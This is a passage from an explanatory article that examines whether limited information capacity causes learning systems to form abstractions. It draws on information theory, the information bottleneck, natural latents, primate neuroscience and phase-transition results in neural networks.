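# Does limited capacity make learning systems form abstractions? Information-theoretic accounts and the evidence from neural networks

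## The claim and the information theory it uses

The capacity threshold claim is the hypothesis that a learning system forms abstractions when, and because, the data contain more information than it can hold. Any such system, whether a brain or an artificial neural network (a program of many simple units with adjustable numerical connections, called weights), can store and pass on only a limited amount of information. An abstraction here is a general concept that keeps what many cases share, drops what differs between them, and can be reused on new cases. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, give the concept of a chair as an example, since size, colour, material and exact shape make no difference to someone who only wants to sit down.

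Genewein and Braun argue that a learner forms abstractions when it has too little capacity to tell some things apart and so treats them alike. On the traditional view, by contrast, abstraction takes extra computation, because the learner has to compare particular things and sort them into groups. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, apply a related idea to large language models, the networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They describe training as keeping only the information that bears on the model's objective. Liu, Tian and Wu (2025), in *The Exploratory Study on the Relationship Between the Failure of Distance Metrics*, add a threshold. They write that new global features "inevitably emerge" once the complexity of a system's information exceeds its capacity for encoding it.

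The claim matters because learners differ in how much they can hold. If limits on capacity produce concepts, a person and a language model, or two language models of different sizes, might form different ones. *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) cites findings that different brains, and networks with different starting weights and designs, often come to represent the same things in similar ways. Conklin and colleagues report more mixed results for language models: those from different developers compress text differently, although all of them end up close to the same theoretical optimum.

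### Entropy and mutual information

The claim uses quantities from information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set out to measure how much information a source produces and how much a channel can carry. The unit is the bit, the amount of information a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store. N such devices have 2^N possible states, so they can store N bits. A teletype machine with 32 symbols sends five bits with each symbol, since 2^5 = 32.

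Sources rarely produce all their symbols equally often, and entropy takes account of this. The entropy of a random variable X is the average number of bits needed to specify its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all the values. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. With n possible values, it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all of them are equally likely. Four equally likely values therefore have an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. A code can then use fewer bits on average by giving the most common value the shortest label. The labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 have an average length of 1.75 bits.

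Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the number of bits that knowing A saves in describing B:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

The term H(B|A) is the average entropy left in B once A is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so A provides as much information about B as B does about A. It is zero when A and B are independent, and for variables with a finite number of values it never exceeds the entropy of either one.

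These quantities do not measure meaning. Shannon excluded it, calling the semantic side of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A bit about the weather in a photograph therefore counts as much as a bit about whose face is in it. Explaining why a learner keeps some bits and drops others requires a separate standard of relevance. The information bottleneck, a later method, provides one by specifying a target for the learner to predict.

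### Representations and codes

A representation Z is the internal variable that a system computes from its input X. In a neural network it is usually the activity of a layer, a group of units that receives signals from the previous group and sends signals to the next. The code from X to Z is lossless if X can be recovered exactly from Z, in which case the mutual information I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(X). It is lossy if Z lacks some of the information about X, in which case no procedure can tell certain inputs apart using only Z.

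Lossless coding saves space by exploiting regularities. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting only statistical structure that spans up to about eight letters, so a good lossless code could roughly halve the length of an English text. This matters for the capacity threshold claim because a dataset can contain much less information than its raw size suggests. A learner can often fit a large dataset into a small space without discarding anything. It has to use a lossy code only when the available space falls below the data's entropy. The JPEG image format, for example, is lossy and drops slight variations of colour that people can hardly see.

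A further result, the data processing inequality, limits what a system can do with a representation once it has one. Suppose a network computes a second representation W from Z alone, without looking at X again. Then

I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z)

No computation on Z can add information about X. Shannon proved a related theorem that passing a source's output through a device with finite memory never raises its entropy, and leaves it unchanged if the device is reversible. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, later layers cannot recover information about an image that an early layer discards. A later layer may fill in a plausible detail based on what the network learned from other images, but this guess adds no information about the current one. So if abstraction helps a learner, it does so in some way other than adding information about the input, such as making the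 remaining information easier to use.

### Sixteen images through a two-bit channel

Suppose a learner sees sixteen equally likely images, which show each of four objects (a cup, a shoe, a book and a key) under each of four kinds of lighting. Specifying an image takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, two for the object and two for the lighting. If the learner can pass on only 2 bits, it has four signals for sixteen images, so some images must share a signal. If it assigns four images to each signal, someone who receives the signal and guesses the exact image will be right a quarter of the time, whichever images share a signal.

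The groupings differ a great deal in what they preserve:

| How the learner groups the images | Bits about the image | Bits about the object | Bits about the lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By object | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| By lighting | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| By pair of objects and pair of lightings | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each group has every object once and every lighting once | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four codes use the full capacity. The code in the top row gives the receiver a general concept of each object that holds under any lighting. With the code in the bottom row, the receiver cannot identify the object or the lighting better than chance, though the signal still carries 2 bits about which image it was. Sixteen images can be divided into four groups of four in 2,627,625 ways, and only one of them sorts the images by object. The 2-bit limit determines how much information the learner loses, but not which of these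 groupings it will use.

Genewein and Braun worked through a small case in which a capacity limit produces an abrupt switch to a general response. A decision-maker faces one of two equally likely tasks and has four available actions. One yields a utility of 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another yields the reverse, a third yields 0.7 in both, and the fourth yields nothing in either. Capacity here is the mutual information between the task and the action, and each unit of it carries a penalty in utility. When the penalty is small, the decision-maker uses 1 bit and picks the best action for each task. As the penalty rises, it chooses between the two specialised actions increasingly at random. When the penalty reaches about 0.55 per nat (a unit of about 1.44 bits), it switches rapidly to the 0.7 action in both tasks, and the mutual information drops to zero.

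The abrupt change depends on the payoffs. If the compromise action earned 0.5 or less, it would never be worth choosing, and the decision-maker would shift gradually toward choosing at random as the penalty on using information rose. The amount of data in the task stays at 1 bit throughout this example, so the shortage comes entirely from raising that penalty.

### Two capacities and the senses of compression

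Writers on this subject use "capacity" to mean two things. Storage capacity is the most information about a training set that a network's weights can hold. Layer capacity is the most information about the current input that a layer's activity can carry. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) distinguish the two by time, with the weights representing the past data the network trained on and the activity representing new inputs as they arrive.

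A network can have too little of one kind of capacity and plenty of the other. Suppose a network trains on a list of 1,000 images drawn at random from the sixteen. The list carries 4,000 bits, but each image carries only 4. A network with room for 1,000 bits in its weights and 10 bits in its narrowest layer cannot memorize the list, though it can pass on every image in full. A network with a million bits of storage and a 2-bit layer could memorize the list but would still have to merge images in that layer. Memorizing a longer list takes more storage, but the layer needs no more capacity because it still handles one image at a time. An argument based on the amount of training data is therefore about storage capacity.

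Each capacity has its own measurement problems. For storage, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per weight for one family of language models. Achille and colleagues instead ask how far one can disturb the weights before performance suffers. Weights that tolerate large changes hold little information about the task. The number of units in a layer does not by itself give the layer's capacity in bits, because a single noiseless unit whose activity can take any real value can in principle carry unlimited information. A layer has a definite capacity only given some noise or some limit on precision. For example, if the noise follows a normal distribution, a unit whose signal has fifteen times the variance of its noise can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits.

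"Compression" can mean that a network's weights hold less information than the training set contains, or that a layer's activity holds less information than the current input contains. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) explicitly distinguishes the two. Earlier work had studied a trade-off between a layer's activity and the test input, and this paper introduces one between the weights and the training data. It also connects the two kinds of compression mathematically, and Achille and colleagues later tightened the connection. Under their assumptions, a network with little information in its weights must also form representations that vary little with irrelevant features of new inputs, such as the lighting in the sixteen images. The bound does not hold in reverse, so compression in a layer does not prove compression in the weights.

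Conklin and colleagues measure the mutual information between pieces of text and the activity of a model's layers, using 10,000 samples from a broad crawl of the web. Their results are direct evidence about the compression of inputs, but only indirect evidence about what the weights retain of the training set. The two are easy to confuse here, because they describe training as the lossy compression of the training data, which sounds like a statement about weights.

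Rajpal and Goodman use the word "compression" even more loosely. They use "parameter-space compression" for cases where networks with different underlying settings arrive at the same representation, and "state-space compression" for cases where a representation predicts its own future better than the separate units do. They measured both in the same network, which had 500 fixed units feeding a small trainable layer. Parameter-space compression reached half of its total change by about the eighth pass through the training data. State-space compression fell at first and reached half of its later rise only at about the fortieth pass.

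### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the reasoning behind the capacity threshold claim comes down to five premises.

1. EXCESS: the data carry more information than the learner can hold, in its weights or in its activity. A learner that formed abstractions while it had room for everything in its data would be a counterexample.
2. SELECTION: a learner that is short of capacity discards the information that matters least to its objective. This would be false if learners under pressure regularly dropped useful information and kept useless information, for example by keeping the lighting when their task was to name the object.
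3. ABSTRACTION: the information that survives is general and reusable. Learners whose compressed representations served the training cases and failed on new ones would show this to be false.
4. THRESHOLD: the change comes at a definite point, where the information in the data overtakes the learner's capacity. Abstraction that grew gradually, or that appeared suddenly at a point unrelated to capacity, would count against it.
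5. CAUSE: the excess brings the abstraction about, and not something else that tends to accompany it. This would be false if learners with ample capacity formed the same abstractions from the same data.

Different authors defend different parts of this argument. Conklin and colleagues argue mainly for SELECTION, Genewein and Braun argue mainly for ABSTRACTION and CAUSE, and THRESHOLD is central to the theorem of Liu and colleagues. CAUSE is the hardest of the five to test by observation alone, because a network may have too little room for its data and also form abstractions without the first explaining the second. To test CAUSE, an experimenter has to vary the capacity while holding the data fixed, or enlarge the dataset without making it more varied.

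## What makes a compressed representation an abstraction

The step ABSTRACTION is the claim that the information that survives compression is general and reusable. Many ways of discarding information don't have this result. JPEG compression, random hashing and blurring, for example, don't group photographs of cups together and separate them from photographs of shoes. A JPEG file keeps nearly everything about how a cup looks. A random hash gives each photograph a short arbitrary label, so two photographs of the same cup get unrelated labels. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the broad pattern of light and dark, so a blurred cup by a window still looks different from a blurred cup under a lamp.

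In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) worked out how many bits a code needs to support every prediction task whose answer stays the same under a chosen set of changes to the image. Mirroring a photograph of a cup, for instance, leaves it a photograph of a cup. They then used this principle to train an image compressor. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it used less than a thousandth as many bits as JPEG without making classification less accurate. Choosing a different set of changes would have produced a compressor that kept different information.

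### What a limit on bits leaves open

The 2-bit limit in the sixteen-image example did not determine whether the learner should sort by object or by lighting. When all images are equally likely and all groups are the same size, I(X;Z) depends only on the number of groups, not on which images are in them. Something besides the number of bits must therefore determine which information the learner keeps. This could be a distortion measure, a function that assigns a penalty to each possible error. If naming the wrong object has a penalty of 1 and other errors have none, sorting by object gives an average penalty of 0 and sorting by lighting gives 3/4. If only lighting errors are penalized, these two values swap. If every wrong image has a penalty of 1, all the groupings average 3/4, so the measure gives no basis for choosing between them.

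Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that an arbitrary choice of distortion measure amounts to "an arbitrary feature selection". They proposed using a relevance variable instead, a second quantity that the code must preserve information about. For a speech recording, this could be the transcript or the speaker's identity. Depending on which is chosen, a code of the same length would keep the words or the voice.

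A "disentangled" representation has a separate part for each independent factor behind the data, such as the object or the lighting. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about both the model and the data, no method can reliably find such a representation from unlabelled examples. This is because another set of factors, each a mixture of the original ones, can generate exactly the same data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that a representation that separates one set of factors must mix up the other, and that even unlimited data would not help.

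Both papers leave open the possibility of solving the problem in practice, because real data have structure and a learner's design can favour some factors over others. A capacity limit might bias a learner in this way, but the example of the sixteen images shows that it is not always enough by itself.

### Summaries that answer a set of queries

Definitions of abstraction differ on what makes information relevant. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) judges relevance by a set of queries and defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries of a system that someone can use to answer them. A physicist who wants to know how fast a block slides down a slope needs its position, its velocity and the angle of the slope, and can ignore the positions of the atoms.

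To score an abstraction, Millidge asks how well someone could answer the queries from the summaries alone. Such a person should assume nothing beyond what the summaries imply, which means adopting the distribution with the highest entropy that is consistent with them. The score is the average difference between the answers this distribution gives and the true ones:

L(x,a) = Σ p(Qᵢ) D[Qᵢ(p(x)) ‖ Qᵢ(m(a))]

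Here p(x) describes the real system, a is the summary, m(a) is the highest-entropy distribution consistent with a, and p(Qᵢ) is the weight of query Qᵢ. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes with a code built for the wrong distribution. Millidge calls L the "leakiness" of the abstraction. An abstraction with L = 0 is perfect for those queries and contains all the information about the system relevant to them.

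The four codes for the sixteen images leak as follows, in bits per image:

| How the learner groups the images | "Which object?" | "Which lighting?" | "Which exact image?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By object | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| By lighting | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| By pair of objects and pair of lightings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each group has every object once and every lighting once | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A query for the exact image does not distinguish the codes. Millidge shows that this query, which requires a full reconstruction of the system, preserves the most information of any query, and that finding the best abstraction for it reduces to ordinary maximum-likelihood statistics. A learner that only has to reconstruct these sixteen images, with every mistake counting the same, gains nothing by sorting them by object.

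Under this definition, an abstraction is good or bad only relative to the queries, as Millidge accepts. If a query ignores the system and always returns the same answer, every abstraction is perfect for it. For the query "what is this photograph's hash?", the hash is a perfect abstraction, although nobody would call it a concept. People also expect a concept to be useful for questions nobody had in mind when they formed it, and the definition leaves this out.

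Jakovác and Telcs (2025), in *Representation and Abstraction*, also define relevance by a task. For them, a relevant feature is a yes-or-no property present in every case where a given decision applies. Having a spine is relevant to deciding whether an animal is a cat, because all cats have one. They treat such features as the prototype of abstraction, and they point out that this makes it hard to equate abstraction with compression. A program that compresses images of a single class need not store the features the images share, since these never vary. It has to store the features that differ from image to image, which a concept of the class would omit.

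### Information that matters far away

Millidge also suggests, on intuitive grounds, that some summaries are useful for many different queries because when many parts of a system interact, they tend to preserve a few kinds of information and scramble the rest. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has built a theory on a similar idea. According to Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, an abstraction usually summarises the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". For example, a mouse running from a cat has to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it can't predict any effect that the movements of the cat's individual hairs will have on it.

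The natural abstraction hypothesis builds on this. According to *LessWrong's Natural Abstraction*, the information about most systems that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, so it can be described with far fewer numbers. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. If this is right, it answers part of the objection about bit limits, because the structure of the world would determine which information is worth keeping, and limited capacity would only have to remove the rest.

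Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the current form of the theory. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable Λ that might explain what they have in common. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: each part on its own determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. A small region of the gas is enough to estimate it accurately, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated regions are nearly independent.

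Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Intuitively, whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common has to pass through the mediating variable. If each part alone determines Λ, then Λ is part of what they have in common, so the mediating variable must determine it too. A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. If two people make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and both use hidden variables that satisfy mediation, a natural latent in one person's model is a function of the variables in the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee.

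They expect that a system that has to predict some observations from others through a channel of limited bandwidth will often come to represent natural latents. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, but it holds in a version of the sixteen-image example. Suppose a learner sees pairs of photographs that show the same object, each under its own independent lighting. The object is then a natural latent, because either photograph is enough to identify it and the photographs share nothing else. If the learner can pass on only 2 bits about one photograph and has to predict the other, the best code identifies the object. With 4 bits it could pass on the whole photograph, including the lighting, and predict equally well, so it is the 2-bit limit that forces it to drop the lighting.

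Suppose instead that each pair shows two unrelated objects under the same lighting. The lighting becomes the natural latent, and the same 2-bit limit favours sorting by lighting. The concept the learner forms therefore depends on how the photographs are paired.

*Natural Abstractions* (Erik, Leon and Lawrence, 2023) raised a general form of this problem. Every definition in Wentworth's programme depends on how a system is divided into variables. In the paper's example, two particles are always on the same side of a line, so the position of one gives information about the position of the other. One could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in this example those two quantities share no information. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems still assume that the two people agree on how to divide the world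 into X₁ and X₂.

Critics also objected that the theorems available in 2023 mostly described what happens at infinite distance, whereas ordinary concepts matter at moderate distances. A gear's rotation speed, for example, matters to someone standing nearby but is lost in noise in another galaxy. This objection is weaker now, because the theorems in *Natural Latents* don't require infinite distance and allow for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain on average about the result of the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

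The empirical part of the hypothesis is much less secure. Erik and colleagues pointed out that no one had proved that the summaries have few dimensions or that learners under pressure would acquire them. The newer results do not fill these gaps. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some systems have no natural latent, not even an approximate one.

Erik and colleagues also objected that mutual information does not depend on how a representation encodes its contents. A one-way permutation scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output keeps all the information in the input, so a definition based only on mutual information would treat the two as equivalent. But a learner could reuse the input and do almost nothing with the output alone.

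### Testing a representation under new conditions

Neuroscientists have a test for abstraction that depends on how a representation arranges its information. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a variable abstract if a linear decoder trained to identify its value from neural activity in some conditions can also do so in others. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity and compares it with a cut-off. The decoder's average accuracy over all ways of choosing training and test conditions is the cross-condition generalization performance, or CCGP. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates this with coloured shapes. An experimenter trains a decoder to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then tests it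 on blue ones.

This test is harder than the usual one, which uses new trials of the conditions the decoder was trained on. In the code in the bottom row of the table, the four signals correspond to the four objects under any single lighting, so a decoder trained under one lighting identifies every object correctly under that lighting. Under any other lighting, each signal corresponds to a different object than it did in training, so the decoder is always wrong. With the code that sorts by object, a decoder trained under one lighting is right under all four.

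Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split these into two equal halves. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two regions of the prefrontal cortex. Shortly before each new image appeared, a decoder trained on all the conditions could read most of the 35 splits, but very few splits generalised to conditions left out of training. In all three regions, the current set of rules and the reward on the previous trial were among those that did. The monkey's previous action generalised in the prefrontal regions but not in the hippocampus, although a decoder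 trained on all the conditions could read it there.

When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for the current set of rules was lower in all three regions, but standard decoding accuracy did not change significantly. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the monkeys depended on how the information was represented as well as on whether it was present.

Another simulation in the same paper matters more for the capacity threshold claim. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. In the last hidden layer, which had 100 units, only those two variables passed the test for abstraction. Yet for all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups, standard decoders could tell which group a digit belonged to, with an average accuracy of 96%. The layer therefore still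 held the information needed to tell the digits apart. An abstraction drops what differs between cases, but in this network, whatever read the layer could do the dropping. The researchers did not measure how many bits about each image the layer kept, so it may have lost other information, such as details of the handwriting.

Nothing in the network's input favoured the split between odd and even digits over the other 34 splits. That split became abstract because the network was trained to report it, so the training task acted as the relevance variable.

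### Measuring abstraction and compression separately

If "abstraction" just meant whatever survives compression, the step ABSTRACTION would be true by definition and no experiment could count against it. To make it testable, an experimenter has to measure two things independently: how many bits a representation keeps about its input, and how well a decoder trained in some conditions works in others. The sixteen images allow every combination of results:

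| | An object decoder works under new lighting | An object decoder fails under new lighting |
|---|---|---|
| The code keeps 2 bits | Groups sorted by object | Groups with every object once and every lighting once |
| The code keeps all 4 bits | Two binary digits for the object and two for the lighting | Sixteen arbitrary labels |

Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for abstraction in this sense. Whether learners that run short of capacity usually end up in the top left cell depends on the learners.

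The test is limited by the experimenter's choice of variables and task conditions. Bernardi and colleagues tried all 35 splits and averaged over every way of holding conditions back, but the conditions all came from the same set of eight. A linear decoder may also miss a concept that a more complicated one could detect. Success on new combinations of familiar objects and lightings does not guarantee success with an unfamiliar kind of lighting.

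*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to new stimuli. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape, and the combination predicted whether they would get a reward. Blue followed by a square led to a reward, for example, but blue followed by a diamond did not. As the animals learned, it became harder to decode the colour, the shape and an irrelevant feature (the shape's width) from their prefrontal neurons, but the rewarded combination remained as easy to decode as before. The experiment then added two new colours that played the same roles as the old ones. The role of a colour was about equally easy to decode early and late in training, but a decoder trained on one pair of colours became better at decoding the other pair.

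In these animals, the representation lost irrelevant detail as it became more abstract, whereas Bernardi and colleagues found abstract variables alongside much other detail. Wójcik and colleagues suspect that the training explains the difference. Their animals faced the whole task from the start, and one feature never mattered. In experiments like that of Bernardi and colleagues, the rules kept changing, and information that was useless in one block became useful in the next. If so, the demands of the task determined how much detail the neurons kept. Neither experiment varied the capacity of the animals' brains, so neither can show that limited capacity produced the abstraction.

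## How a limit on information produces categories

In information theory, one can set the limit on information to any value and calculate the best possible code, whereas an experimenter can't adjust the capacity of an animal's brain at will. In several well-understood cases, the best code gains or loses a whole category when a control quantity reaches an exact value, called a critical point. These results are proofs, so they support the step THRESHOLD more firmly than any experiment could. They also identify the control quantity exactly, and it differs from the one in the capacity threshold claim.

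### Rate and distortion

Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes a trade-off between the number of bits a code spends on each input (the rate) and the average penalty for the errors it leaves (the distortion). The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits that keep the average penalty at or below a chosen level D:

R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all codes with an average penalty of at most D

In the sixteen-image example, suppose the penalty is 1 for naming the wrong object and 0 otherwise. The best code then records nothing about the lighting, whatever error rate is allowed. Naming every object correctly takes 2 bits per image. If one answer in ten can be wrong, about 1.37 bits per image are enough, provided the code encodes long runs of images together. If three in four can be wrong, no bits are needed, because guessing achieves that error rate.

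To find the best codes, one gives the errors a weight β and minimises a single sum:

I(X;Z) + β × (average distortion)

The weight β is an exchange rate, the amount of information worth spending to reduce the distortion by one unit. As Tishby and colleagues explain, the best code then has the form

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β d(x,z)) / N(x)

Here d(x,z) is the penalty for representing the input x by the signal z, and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is zero, the penalties have no effect and the signal is independent of the image. In the sixteen-image example, as β rises, the signal can be used to identify the object more and more reliably, and all four categories become more distinct together. With other choices of d, the categories appear one after another.

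### Clusters that split as the temperature falls

Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, worked out when this happens in clustering, which sorts data points into groups around a few representative points. The distortion is the squared distance from a data point to its representative. Rose borrowed the term "temperature" from physics for 1/β, which starts high and is lowered slowly.

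At a high temperature, every data point belongs equally to every cluster. All the representatives sit at the average of the data, so there is effectively one cluster. Moving two of them slightly apart would reduce distortion, but the penalty for the extra bits would be larger. As the temperature falls, distortion counts for more, and eventually the reduction outweighs the penalty. Rose proved that a cluster splits when the temperature falls to twice the variance of its data along the direction in which they are most spread out. The representatives move apart along that direction.

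Suppose a learner sees objects of four equally common lengths: 5, 7, 13 and 15 cm. The variance is 17, so above a temperature of 34 the best code treats every object as 10 cm long. When the temperature falls to 34, this single cluster begins to split into short and long objects. At a temperature of 10, the representatives are at about 6 and 14 cm, and the code carries about 0.96 bits, close to the 1 bit needed to tell short from long. The variance within each cluster is now about 1, so the clusters don't split again until the temperature falls to 2, when the code begins to separate all four lengths.

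Rose also ran the method on points from six round groups of equal spread. The number of clusters grew from one to six as the temperature fell. When the temperature reached the level set by the groups' spread, the clusters broke up all at once, because a round group has no preferred direction for a split. Rose's plots show six clusters at a temperature of about 29 and nineteen at about 17. A larger budget kept producing finer distinctions, but after the sixth cluster they no longer matched the groups that generated the data.

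The critical temperatures are harder to calculate after the first split, because they depend on how the existing clusters share the data points. Rose's earlier thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, computes the first critical value exactly and later ones only approximately.

### The information bottleneck

Squared distance suits errors about length, but not errors about photographs or speech. For these, the information bottleneck uses a relevance variable Y, and looks for the code that minimises

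I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The information bottleneck method scores a representation by taking β times the number of bits it carries about the target and subtracting the number it carries about the input. If β is 1 or less, no representation scores higher than one that ignores the input, because a representation can't carry more bits about the target than about the input it comes from. Researchers have used the method to cluster documents and to model how languages name colours.

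Tishby and colleagues proved that the best code satisfies three equations at once:

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]) / N(x)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

The first has the same form as the rate-distortion solution, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D as the penalty. D measures how much the prediction based on the category differs from the prediction based on the input. Two inputs therefore belong in the same category if they lead to similar predictions about the target, however different they look. The choice of target determines this penalty, so nobody has to specify it separately.

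The difficulty is that the penalties depend on the categories and the categories depend on the penalties. Tishby and colleagues deal with this by repeated correction:

1. Choose a value of β and a starting guess about the categories, including what each one predicts about the target.
2. Use the first equation to work out how strongly each input belongs to each category.
3. Use the second to work out how common each category now is.
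4. Use the third to update what each category predicts, by averaging over the inputs that belong to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing changes.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of cloud, and rain follows them 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. A learner that has to predict rain starts with two equally common categories, one predicting a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. If β is 1, one round of the algorithm moves these predictions to about 52.5% and 47.5%. Further rounds bring them together at 50%, so the two categories become one. If β is 4, the first round moves the predictions apart, to about 60% and 40%, and they settle at about 84% and 16%. The learner now has one category for clouds that usually bring rain and another for clouds that usually don't.

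The changeover comes at exactly β = 2. The next comes at about β = 51, where each category starts to split into its two kinds of cloud. It comes so late because the finer distinction adds very little information about rain. The two broad categories take 1 bit and provide 0.390 bits about rain, while telling all four kinds apart takes 2 bits and provides 0.405.

### A Gaussian example

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem exactly for inputs and targets that together follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. In this case the best code consists of weighted sums of the input measurements, with noise added. One can break the input into independent components, each with its own correlation r with the target, and a component enters the best code only when

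β > 1/r²

Consider a weather station that has to send a short message from which others will predict tomorrow's weather. Suppose today's temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with tomorrow's, today's wind speed has a correlation of 0.5 with tomorrow's, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The critical values are 1/0.81, or about 1.23, for temperature and 1/0.25 = 4 for wind. Chechik and colleagues' formulas then give the best message at each β:

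| β | Bits about today's temperature | Bits about today's wind | Bits about tomorrow (at most 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 4.36 | 2.52 | 1.39 |

A station limited to 1.84 bits or less should leave out the wind, even though the wind is informative. The first small fraction of a bit used to describe temperature provides information about tomorrow at a rate of 0.81 bits per bit, compared with 0.25 for wind. The rate for temperature falls as the message describes it more precisely, reaching 0.25 when the message carries 1.84 bits about temperature. Beyond that point, the station should divide additional bits between the two.

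The threshold is exact, but crossing it makes little difference at first. The wind's weight in the message is zero at β = 4 and grows smoothly from there. The number of quantities in the message jumps from one to two, but both mutual informations change smoothly, so the message's predictions of tomorrow's weather don't suddenly improve.

Exact solutions like this one are rare. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2023) gives another, which replaces mutual information with measures based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences.

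### Predicting when a network learns a new class

Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, extended the condition beyond the Gaussian case. They define a critical point as a value of β at which the current best code stops being a minimum of the objective. Just beyond it, some small change to the code makes an improvement. They proved that this happens when

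β = 1/ρ²

Here ρ is the strongest correlation between input and target that the current code has not captured. Each category has a highest correlation that can be reached by assigning numbers to its inputs and targets, and ρ is the largest of these across all categories. For the clouds, ρ² is 0.5 while there is one category, which gives the first critical value of 2. Within each of the two later categories, ρ² is about 0.0196, which gives a critical value of 51.

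The formula implies that a learner acquires easy classes before hard ones as β rises, because label noise weakens the correlation. Wu and Fischer also conjectured that a task with n classes has at most n − 1 critical points.

In a small artificial problem with three inputs and three classes, the condition gave both critical points exactly. At the first, one class separated from the other two, and at the second, those two separated from each other. Nobody can solve the bottleneck equations exactly for images, so Wu and Fischer trained a separate neural network for each value of β on an approximate version of the objective and compared the results with their predictions.

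One test used MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3, with labels deliberately made wrong at a different rate for each digit. The networks learned the digits in the order 2, 3, 0, 1, from the least noisy labels to the noisiest, as the theory implies. The predicted critical values of β for 3 and 0 closely matched those at which the networks began to recognise these digits. The networks learned 1 at a lower β than predicted, and Wu and Fischer suggest that the approximate objective may be responsible.

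The other test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the labels wrong. Wu (2020), in the thesis *Intelligence, physics and information*, reports a predicted value of 1.0483 for the first critical point and an observed value of 1.048. The algorithm predicted nine critical points, the maximum under the conjecture. Several matched visible jumps in the networks' accuracy, and a gap in the predictions between β = 1.21 and β = 1.61 matched a range where the information rose smoothly. But some predicted points had no obvious counterpart in the measurements, and the algorithm seemed to miss later jumps. The evidence is therefore good for the onset of learning but weaker for the full sequence of classes.

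Wu's thesis also reports that networks with 128 units per layer, trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart with noisy labels, began to learn only at a higher β than predicted. Wu attributes this to insufficient capacity for the problem.

### What moves the thresholds

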